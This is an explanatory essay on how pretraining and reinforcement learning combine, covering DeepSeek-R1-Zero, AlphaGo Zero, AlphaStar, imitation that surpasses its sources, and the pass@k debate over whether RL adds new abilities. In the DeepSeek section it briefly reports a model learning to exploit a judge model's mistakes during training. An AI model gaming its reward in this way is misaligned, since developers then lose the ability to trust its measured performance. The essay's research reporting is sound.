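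A signal this weak can be enough if the model is already close to succeeding. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, picking out one particular 50-token answer from all possible strings of that length takes 50 × log₂(50,000), or about 780 bits. A model that produces the answer 1 per cent of the time lacks only log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, because pretraining has already supplied the other 774. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes −log p, where p is the model's probability of producing the answer, as the number of bits the model still lacks.

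The one-bit limit applies only to the reward. An agent that also trains to predict a terminal's output, as some agents in the previous section did, can learn from every token of that output.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a related result for a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns and each question has one correct answer. If the base model gives that answer with probability α, the number of attempts needed for the model to give it reliably grows as 1/α. For a model that begins with random guesses, the number grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

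They also consider a checker that approves or rejects the answer after every token. Random guessing would then need about 50,000 tries per token on average, or 2.5 million for the whole 50-token answer. That is far fewer than 10²³⁵, but a checker that can assess each token must already contain a lot of information about the answer, so in practice it would be close to a demonstration.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

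Developers usually fine-tune a base model on examples of good answers before they begin reinforcement learning. The best-known exception is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from a base model with rewards alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) explains that the company skipped fine-tuning because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. R1-Zero received no worked solutions during reinforcement learning. An automatic check rewarded correct answers, and a second reward encouraged the model to set out its reasoning and answer in the requested format.

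Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, average accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent. The model's answers also grew much longer and included more checking and more attempts at a different approach.

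DeepSeek acknowledged that versions of the test problems might have been in the pretraining text. Its next model, R1, solved 75 per cent of the problems on the 2025 examination, which came out after R1's training. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of these results.

R1-Zero, however, started from a base model with 671 billion parameters that had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek says this text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of written reasoning. It says this let the base model propose plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then found and strengthened the good ones. Part of this head start came from OpenAI's models, whose answers appeared on some of the web pages.

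If a model solves a problem 15.6 per cent of the time, a rate equal to the starting score, a group of 16 attempts has a 93 per cent chance of including a success. If the chance per attempt had been one in a billion, all 5.3 million attempts in the run would together have had only about a 0.5 per cent chance of including one.

Those attempts gave the model at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were correct, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. The base model's weights take up about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits each. The facts and notation that R1-Zero uses must therefore have come almost entirely from pretraining. It is harder to divide its skill between pretraining and reinforcement learning, because a few bits can change a model's behaviour a great deal if they determine which of its habits it uses. It is a separate question whether R1-Zero can do anything the base model couldn't already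 do with enough attempts.

DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, which would have made the reward less sparse. It found such steps hard to define and judge. When it used a model as the judge, the model being trained learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Earlier in the project, the same kind of training had failed on two smaller base models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. They began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning needs a large enough base model.

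Size cannot be the only explanation, because *DeepSeek-R1* also reports success with Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 examination, compared with 7.9 per cent for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B because it was released before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, and so could not have picked up o1's style from the web. The model was also specialised for mathematics, which suggests that the content of pretraining matters as well as the model's size.

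### Checking and backtracking

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which pretraining content matters for reinforcement learning. They trained two base models, a Qwen and a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters each, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models did badly at first. After 250 steps of identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent.

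Before reinforcement learning, Qwen was already more likely than Llama to check its results, backtrack from failed approaches, set subgoals and work backwards from the target. There was therefore little in Llama's attempts for reinforcement learning to strengthen. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama showed more of these habits overall but still seldom backtracked.

To find out whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on a small set of example solutions before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. They had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write solutions that displayed chosen habits. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better. When the examples contained no reasoning, or only meaningless filler of the same length, it stayed at about 30 to 35 per cent, so longer answers alone were not enough.

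Priming worked equally well when every example reached a wrong answer, as long as the solutions showed the right habits. This finding complicates Sutton's argument that a prior must be a guess about some truth. The examples gave Llama no correct answers to copy, but they gave it a way of working, and the reward then indicated which habits were useful. When the examples included all four habits, training strengthened checking and backtracking and reduced the other two.

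Gandhi and colleagues also tried to supply the habits through pretraining. They examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text and found that checking and backtracking were rare even there. They selected documents that did show the habits, had a model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen had. It improved only a little when the pretraining used a control set of the same size and format that contained few of the habits.

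This is strong evidence that habits acquired before reinforcement learning can determine how much a model gains from it. Adding the missing habits took only 8.3 million tokens, a tiny amount by the standards of pretraining. But the experiments used small models and one puzzle that rewards trial and error, and Gandhi and colleagues expect that other tasks may depend on other habits.

### What pretraining has to supply

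Karpathy worked on an early web agent as part of an OpenAI effort called Universe. He doubted that games would lead to general AI and wanted an agent that could do office work, such as an accountant's. He told Patel that it was so early that they should not have been working on it. Rewards were very rare, as they are in games such as Minecraft that require long chains of actions, but he thought the underlying problem was that the network lacked useful representations, the internal descriptions it forms of its input.

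Good representations make success more frequent and also help a model learn more from each success. If a network with random weights happens to submit a web form by clicking at random, it learns very little, because it has little basis for recognising a similar button on another page. A pretrained language model already represents "submit" and "send" in similar ways, so what it learns on one page is more likely to help on the next.

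The proof by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu includes a version of this effect. They assume the network's representations allow the correct next token to outscore every other token by at least a margin γ. The number of attempts needed grows as 1/γ², so a model with half the margin needs four times as many attempts, even if it starts with the same success rate. The proof takes these representations as given, whereas in a real language model most of them come from pretraining.

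A fairly small amount of pretraining may be enough for reinforcement learning to work on simple problems. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a 1-billion-parameter model at different points in its pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, less than a three-thousandth of what Llama 3 was trained on, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 2 to about 18 per cent. Results were unreliable between 4 and 10 billion tokens, where some runs failed to improve even though they differed from the others only in their random choices. On harder problems, the choice of pretraining text mattered more than the size of the model, which fits the results for Qwen and Llama.

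Specialised tasks can still have a cold start. *VeriGraph* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent that must record the evidence for its conclusions in a graph. At first it made so many formatting errors that its answers rarely reached the final judge. Its developers had to train it on example solutions before reinforcement learning could improve it much.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a similarly poor start with programs in Dafny, a language whose tools can prove that a program meets its specification. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Programs that compiled earned partial credit even if the proof failed, so the model had some reward to learn from before it could produce a full proof. According to the paper, the higher reward does not by itself show that the model became better at verification.

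More imitation before reinforcement learning is not always better. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on examples of tool use and began reinforcement learning after 1, 8 or 16 passes through the examples. The runs that started after 1 and 16 passes eventually collapsed. According to the paper, imitation should last long enough for the model to learn the substance of the examples but end before it absorbs too much of their noise. The paper looks for that point by tracking the length of the model's answers and its pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k is a sensible guide because a group of attempts needs only one success to provide a signal.

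Robot training involves a similar trade-off. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) distinguishes a robot's reliability from its coverage, the range of conditions it can handle. Training on demonstrations can improve one while reducing the other. The paper recommends judging a pretrained robot partly by how much later training can improve it.

An agent can also learn from its own experience before any rewards are available. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) compares agents that had only imitated experts with agents that had also learned from the results of their own actions. All the agents then received the same reinforcement learning on tasks such as online shopping and household chores in a text game. Those with early experience almost always finished with higher scores. However, every run had the same number of training steps, so the pure imitators might have caught up with more practice.

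## Games learned with and without human examples

Games offer a fairly direct test of how much it helps to start from human examples, because developers can run millions of matches and then play a system that began with such examples against one that did not.

AlphaZero, Sutton's favourite example, grew out of work on Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to control more of the grid than their opponent. In 2017, DeepMind matched a program called AlphaGo Zero against predecessors trained on human games. AlphaZero came soon afterwards and applied much the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go.

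### How the two programs learned

The original AlphaGo used two neural networks. The policy network learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved through reinforcement learning in games against itself. The value network learned from self-play games to estimate which player would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo used both in a tree search, which looks ahead by simulating possible continuations. The policy network selected promising moves to simulate, and the value network evaluated the resulting positions together with rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end. A version called AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in 2016.

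AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, has a single network that starts from random weights. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate, v, of who will win. The program then runs 1,600 simulations before it plays. At each step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest total of Q and U. Q is the average estimate for the positions that the move has led to so far, and U is a bonus:

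U = c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

P is the network's probability for the move and c is a constant. The bonus favours moves that have a high P and that the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as the search returns to a move, so the results of looking ahead gradually outweigh the network's initial probability.

The search usually chooses much better moves than the network would on its own, so its choices can serve as training targets. If π is the share of visits that the search gave each move and z is the result of the game (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss), training reduces

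(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where p is the network's probability for each move. The first term improves the estimate of who will win, and the second makes the network's preferences more like the search's. A better network then makes the next search stronger. During training, the program also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities for the current position, with a weight of one quarter, so that it may try any legal move.

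This method avoids the cold-start problem because every game of Go has a winner, even when both players play very badly. The program also plays against a copy of itself, so each game provides a useful signal from the start of training.

### What the 2017 matches compared

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. This version won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

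The programs differed in several ways besides their use of human games. The table gives their Elo ratings, which measure relative strength. A program rated 200 points above its opponent wins about three games in four.

| Program | Started from human games | Handcrafted features and rollouts | Network design | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Yes | Old | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | New | 4,858 |
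| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | No | New | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is poor evidence about the value of human games, because the two programs also differed in network design. Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same set of self-play games and found that changing the type of layer improved playing strength by over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. AlphaGo Master, which began with human games as Lee did, was 1,119 points stronger than Lee, while the final Zero was 1,446 points stronger than Lee.

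The match against Master is a much better comparison because the two programs shared a network design, learning algorithm and search method. But Zero's 327-point lead could still come from leaving out the human games, the handcrafted features or the rollouts, and the paper gives no training time for Master. In the blog post *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), Silver and Hassabis wrote that the new program was stronger because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". They may be right, but the paper doesn't report a direct test, which would start Zero's own training from human games and change nothing else.

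Silver and colleagues ran a cleaner test of imitation alone. They trained a network of Zero's design to predict moves from amateur games, then tested it and the self-taught network on professional games. The imitator predicted 54.3 per cent of the professionals' moves and the self-taught network 49.0 per cent, but the self-taught player was beating the imitator within its first 24 hours of training. It also made smaller errors when predicting who won the professional games, 0.177 against 0.207, although one sentence in the paper states the reverse.

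This supports Sutton's distinction between knowing what people would do and knowing what works. It also shows that learning from human games in Go was worth less than a day of training. But the system that imitated humans had no reinforcement learning afterwards, and defenders of pretraining do not claim that imitation alone is enough.

The self-play games also bear on the claim that human concepts limit a learner. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human corner sequences, then came to prefer variations that professionals did not know. It was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", a type of capturing sequence that people learn early. AlphaGo Zero learned much of what people knew about Go without human games, which suggests that many human concepts reflect the game itself. Starting from human games had not stopped the earlier AlphaGo from surprising professionals with new moves.

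### StarCraft and Minecraft

DeepMind again used human data for its next major game, StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time with only a partial view of the opponent. *StarCraft II* (2017) reports that standard reinforcement learning agents could not beat the easiest built-in opponent. Two years later, AlphaStar reached the highest league and ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players.

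An agent playing StarCraft II has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and makes thousands of decisions in a game, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will use aircraft badly when it first tries them and lose more often, so training will discourage aircraft before it learns to use them well. The agent is extremely unlikely to discover by chance the whole sequence of building aircraft and using them skilfully.

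AlphaStar therefore began by imitating 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, it received a penalty for moving away from the imitated policy, and often a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues tested how much each use of human data contributed:

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without reinforcement learning | 936 |
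| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the imitated policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a player that never acts is rated 0 and the built-in "very easy" opponent is rated 418. The agent without human data was worse than the easiest opponent, as in 2017. More surprisingly, reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the rating from imitation when nothing kept the agent close to human play. Most of the later gain came from using the human data throughout training. Pretraining may therefore be most useful when later training preserves the variety it supplied.

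The experiment used one map, one pairing of armies and a limited amount of training, so it cannot show that learning from scratch would always fail. Human data also limited AlphaStar's exploration. In one small example, AlphaStar could select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can, but it didn't seem to exploit this ability. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the human prior, and they welcomed it because they wanted fair matches. AlphaStar still surpassed the average player it copied. After imitation alone, it ranked above 84 per cent of people, and further training took it above nearly all of them.

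Minecraft shows how quickly evidence that human data is necessary can go out of date. A player has to collect wood, make tools and dig for better materials before mining a diamond. In 2022, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained an agent called VPT on about 70,000 hours of internet videos. The videos did not record which keys the players pressed, so the team recorded the keys paid players pressed and used their games to train another network to infer the missing data. After further reinforcement learning, VPT could sometimes make a diamond pickaxe. An agent that started the same reinforcement learning from random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to collect wood reliably.

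In 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their agent, DreamerV3, had collected diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. It learns a model of the game from its own play and practises on sequences that this model predicts. Its task was easier than VPT's in some respects. DreamerV3 chose from a short list of actions that included ready-made crafting commands, whereas VPT used a mouse and keyboard as people do. Blocks also broke faster for DreamerV3, and its goal was a diamond rather than a diamond pickaxe. Both agents received rewards for intermediate items, so they could start learning long before they reached a diamond. The result therefore shows that learning to play Minecraft does not always require human video, but not that DreamerV3 could have completed VPT's version of the task without it.

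### When other players are people

In Diplomacy, players control seven European powers and need allies to make much progress. Anton Bakhtin and colleagues studied a version without messages, so players had to infer one another's intentions from their moves. In 2021, they reported that an agent trained from scratch by self-play did better than human experts in a two-player variant. They then trained an agent from scratch for the seven-player game, and its strategy was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games.

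Game theory explains the difference. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an optimal strategy guarantees a player a minimum average result, whatever the opponent does. With seven players who sometimes cooperate, several conventions can each work well as long as everyone follows the same one, just as driving on the left is safe where everyone else does it. Self-play can settle on a convention that no person uses, and more self-play will not reveal the mistake because every copy follows that convention.

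In a follow-up, Bakhtin and colleagues trained agents to improve their results while staying fairly close to a model of human play. Two of these agents entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Both had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games.

This complicates Sutton's distinction between predicting people and predicting the world, because in Diplomacy the other players are a large part of the world. A record of how people play is evidence about what will happen after a move. An agent could learn the same conventions by playing with people, but it would need a great many hours of their time. Much office work resembles Diplomacy because a report or a negotiation succeeds only if other people respond well.

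### Playing better than the people it copied

A network trained only to imitate people can sometimes outperform every person it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained networks to predict the next character in written records of online games. Each network's data included only games by players rated below a certain level, and the network received no reward for winning.

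A network trained on games by players rated at most 1000 reached a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500, and one trained on games by players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. A player would normally score about 93 per cent against an opponent rated 450 points lower. A third network, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not outperform the best of those players.

The improvement depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability it predicts for a human player. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely move. Suppose many weak players find the right move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise make one of six different mistakes, each 10 per cent of the time. A model that copies these frequencies finds the right move 40 per cent of the time, while one that always picks the most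 common move finds it every time, because no single mistake is as common as the right move.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that only copies how often players choose each move cannot outperform the best player if every player contributes equally and faces the same positions. Its expected reward is the average of the players' expected rewards. Lowering the temperature helps only if the most common choice is good enough. If 60 per cent of players make the same mistake, then at zero temperature the model will make it every time.

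In the chess experiment, a low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average. Much of the benefit came from a few positions where a blunder would have greatly reduced that chance. The researchers suggest that the third network failed to improve because stronger players choose less varied moves, and they did find less variety in its training games. But none of the networks clearly exceeded 1500, and their play may also have been limited by their size, only 50 million parameters, and by not having the board as input.

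Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish this vote from two other ways a model can outperform its sources. They trained a small language model on paragraphs about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts. When each of 100 experts knew 20 per cent of the facts and their errors were independent, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly.

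People who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, so a vote can go wrong. A model can still do well if those who know a subject write more about it. For two sources a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that beating both requires

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is the quality of a source's answer to a question and g is the probability that an answer in the training data came from that source. In other words, the better source on a question must tend to be the one that writes about it more. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since it guarantees only that the model beats the average of the two sources. It helps explain how a language model can discuss both cryptography and international law better than most cryptographers or lawyers could.

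The other possibility is that a model combines facts from different sources. If one source contains a person's country of birth and another contains that country's capital, the model might name the capital of the person's birth country, even though neither source contains enough information to identify it.

These results refute little more than the simplest form of the ceiling claim, that an imitator cannot outperform the best person it imitates. Voting selects a move that people already make, and the other two methods use facts that people already know. Zhang and colleagues explicitly say that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond those of human experts. To find its new corner sequences, AlphaGo Zero needed a way to detect that an unpopular move was better.

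### Whether Go is a special case

Karpathy thinks Go is such a simple, closed environment that it is hard to see how AlphaGo Zero's method would apply to the messy real world. He essentially describes Go as a harder version of noughts and crosses.

AlphaGo Zero had advantages that most learners lack. It knew the rules exactly, so it could simulate the result of any sequence of moves without error. Without search, its final network had a rating of 3,055, which is 2,130 points lower than with search and slightly below the first AlphaGo that beat a professional. It could also play games very quickly. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, while the program played 4.9 million in three days. Its success also did not depend on anyone's habits, because a forced win works however the opponent plays.

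StarCraft has a clear winner, and DeepMind could run 16,000 games at once for each agent it was training, but these conditions aren't enough for an agent to learn the game without human examples. Go also has a score that distinguishes between two very bad players. In StarCraft, an agent has to destroy all its opponent's buildings to win, which random play will hardly ever do. The rewards for intermediate items in Minecraft partly solve this problem, but people had to choose them.

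Sutton had answered a similar objection shortly before Karpathy wrote. The developers of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, had to train it separately for each game, so the philosopher Toby Ord wondered whether reinforcement learning provides enough information to learn more than one thing. When Patel relayed this to Sutton, he replied that "the idea is totally general". He said that a person lives in one world, where chess and Atari games are just different situations, and that MuZero's developers had not been trying to build one agent for all the games.

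MuZero and DreamerV3 support part of this answer because both learned to predict the effects of their actions instead of receiving the rules. But a general method can still be impractical if it needs too many attempts. A system can play millions of games of Go, but an agent that negotiates contracts can't practise that often, so it must apply what it learned in one situation to the next. Sutton himself told Patel that such transfer is critical and that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere". He thinks that systems generalise well only when researchers adjust them until they do.

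Patel suggested that language models are an exception, since they have progressed from simple sums to a wide range of Olympiad problems. Sutton was unconvinced because nobody knows exactly what their training data contained. That is a fair criticism of language models as scientific evidence, but a weaker reason not to build on them. An agent that must learn from a few hundred expensive attempts needs a source for its ability to generalise, and the games offer no example of an agent that acquired this ability from scratch.

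## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the pretrained model lacked

A language model that scores higher after reinforcement learning may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. The ceiling claim depends heavily on which happened. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, human text limits the result however long the training lasts.

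### Counting the problems a model can solve

To test whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable, researchers compare pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, before and after training. Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test on any given attempt. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90 per cent chance on 70 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest.

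| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 16 | 28% | 70% |
| 60 | 70% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model does far better than the base model. The two perform equally well at about 60 attempts, and after that the base model solves problems that the trained model never will. This advantage helps only someone who can recognise a right answer, because in 256 attempts at a problem the base model produces about five right answers and 251 wrong ones.

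To estimate pass@k, researchers sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k that contain no correct answer. If 2 out of 10 answers are correct and k is 3, then 56 of the 120 possible groups contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 53 per cent.

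### The crossing in real models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model of 8 billion with versions trained with reinforcement learning. They tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, with 128 attempts per problem on some sets and 1,024 on others. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared on programming problems and on mathematics problems with pictures, although the starting models there had already had some fine-tuning.

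In one run, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. These are the percentages of the other problems that it solved:

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Part of the decline looks like ordinary overfitting. Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt accuracy rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on other problems. A larger set of training problems might have slowed the decline. The decline also did not appear on every test. On MATH500, an easier test, all six reinforcement learning algorithms compared produced models that matched or slightly outperformed the base model at 256 attempts.

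Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model had solved. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one stretch of 51 programming problems, a trained model solved one that its starting model had missed and failed four that its starting model had solved. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more often and does not give it new ones.

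Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's answers, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions beat its base model at every k. In this comparison, imitation extended what a model could do and reinforcement learning did not, roughly the opposite of what one would expect from Sutton's argument. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, starting from a base model almost a hundred times larger.

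### What the theory permits

GRPO penalises a model for moving away from a reference model, here the base model. Let q(y) be the base model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) the trained model's probability, R(y) the reward and β the weight of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise the average of

R(y) − β log(π(y)/q(y))

over the answers the trained model gives. At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the average. That is true only if the expression above has the same value for every answer, which gives

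π(y) = q(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the base model gives an answer probability zero, the trained model does too. This is the mathematical form of the claim that the base model is a ceiling.

The bound is very loose, however. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model's last step turns scores into probabilities that are always above zero, so every possible answer has some chance. The formula can also make a tiny probability much larger. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β at 0.05, a correct answer's weight grows by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. An answer that the base model gives once in a million attempts then has a probability of 485/(485 + 1), or about 99.8 per cent.

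The formula also multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every problem. The best policy would therefore solve each problem at least as often as the base model, and pass@k could not fall for any k. So the crossing that Yue and colleagues found must come from how training works in practice rather than from the objective. Adding a small penalty did not prevent the crossing. Single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same, and pass@128 became much lower.

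In practice, the cold-start problem limits what reinforcement learning can teach, since a one-in-a-million answer takes a million attempts on average to appear once. But the formula treats each question separately, whereas a model uses the same weights for all of them, so learning from a problem it can solve changes its chances on one it has never solved. If the two problems share a method, those chances may rise a great deal without a single success on the harder one. If training instead makes one approach dominant everywhere, problems that need another approach may become harder. Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities therefore depends largely on how well a model generalises from one problem to another.

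### Longer training and more attempts

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that most published runs are too short. NVIDIA says it showed with its method ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) that many more training steps can expand the range of problems a model can solve. ProRL penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model but periodically replaces that reference with the current model. Each replacement makes the improved policy the new q in the formula, so an answer's probability can keep growing from one stage to the next.

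Wu and colleagues, three of whom work at NVIDIA, gave two ProRL models and several others up to 16,384 attempts at each problem. They sorted the problems by which models solved them at least once.

| Trained model | Solved before and after training | Only after | Only before | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, second version (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Phi-4 reasoning model (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
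| OLMo-2 (1 billion), mathematics only | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceeded gains for all eight trained models in the study, though for some by only a few problems. Chance alone would not produce more losses than gains so consistently, but it explains some of the changes, because a model that solves a problem about once in 8,000 attempts will often fail every time in a sample of that size.

The totals hide large differences between tasks. On one graph-colouring puzzle, an early ProRL model succeeded 96 per cent of the time with a single attempt, compared with 12 per cent for its starting model, but both solved every instance within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28 per cent with one attempt and the starting model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30 per cent and the starting model 40 per cent. On three other puzzles, including another form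 of graph colouring, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tried, so it could solve some problems that its starting model could not solve in that many attempts.

The ProRL models started from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, which left less for reinforcement learning to add than with OLMo-2. Of the problems OLMo-2 solved after training, 10 per cent were ones its starting model had not solved, compared with about 2 per cent for ProRL's second version. However, the OLMo-2 comparison used only 256 attempts, so the starting model might have solved some of these problems with a few thousand.

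Wu and colleagues also trained one Qwen mathematics model in two ways on the same problems. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model solved at least as many problems as before on all six tests. After training with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, it solved fewer on four of the six. On one test, the DAPO version solved 41 per cent of the problems when given a single attempt, compared with 36 per cent for the fine-tuned version, but with 256 attempts it solved 55 per cent compared with 67. So neither the training problems nor additional training in general explains the loss of range.

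NVIDIA later acknowledged that ProRL's gains level off after thousands of steps. Its next method, BroRL, has the model make many more attempts at each problem. This fits a smaller experiment by Yue and colleagues, in which raising the number of attempts per question from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@128.

### How training uses up variety

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked entropy to measure how quickly a model stops exploring. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and zero when it puts all of it on one. In runs with 11 base models from four families, entropy fell sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero. The first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the improvement in accuracy.

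A simple curve described the relation between the two:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Here R is accuracy on test problems, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and its data. When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1 and accuracy reaches its maximum, b − a. The remaining improvement at any entropy is a(exp(H) − 1). If entropy falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the remaining improvement shrinks from 0.82a to 0.11a, so the model has already made 87 per cent of the gain that was possible at 0.6.

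Reinforcement learning usually lowers a pretrained model's entropy because the model's confident choices are usually its better ones. When a likely token leads to success, training makes it even likelier and entropy falls. Entropy rises when a rare token leads to success and training raises its probability, but this is much less common. Training can therefore narrow the model's range of answers more quickly when pretraining has given it a better start.

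This ceiling applies only when nothing in the training method maintains entropy. When Cui and colleagues limited the adjustments to the tokens most responsible for the fall in entropy, their models kept exploring and reached higher accuracy in mathematics. Lower entropy doesn't fully explain why trained models fail on problems the base model could solve. Yue and colleagues made a trained model choose more randomly until its entropy matched the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. Wu and colleagues found trained models whose token choices had become more varied while their final answers had become less varied.

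### Lucky guesses

The answer to every AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64 per cent chance of hitting it at least once in 1,024 tries and is almost certain to hit it in 8,192. Models don't guess evenly, but when they get many attempts, some of the answers marked correct on an answer-only test will come from bad reasoning. This helps a base model with scattered answers more than a trained model with consistent ones. The objection applies especially to Wu and colleagues' result for the 2024 AIME, where ProRL's starting model led the trained model by 93 per cent to 83 after 8,192 attempts.

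*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO beat its base model at every number of attempts per problem up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had graded the same trained model on its AIME answers alone and found that the base model overtook it as the number of attempts grew.

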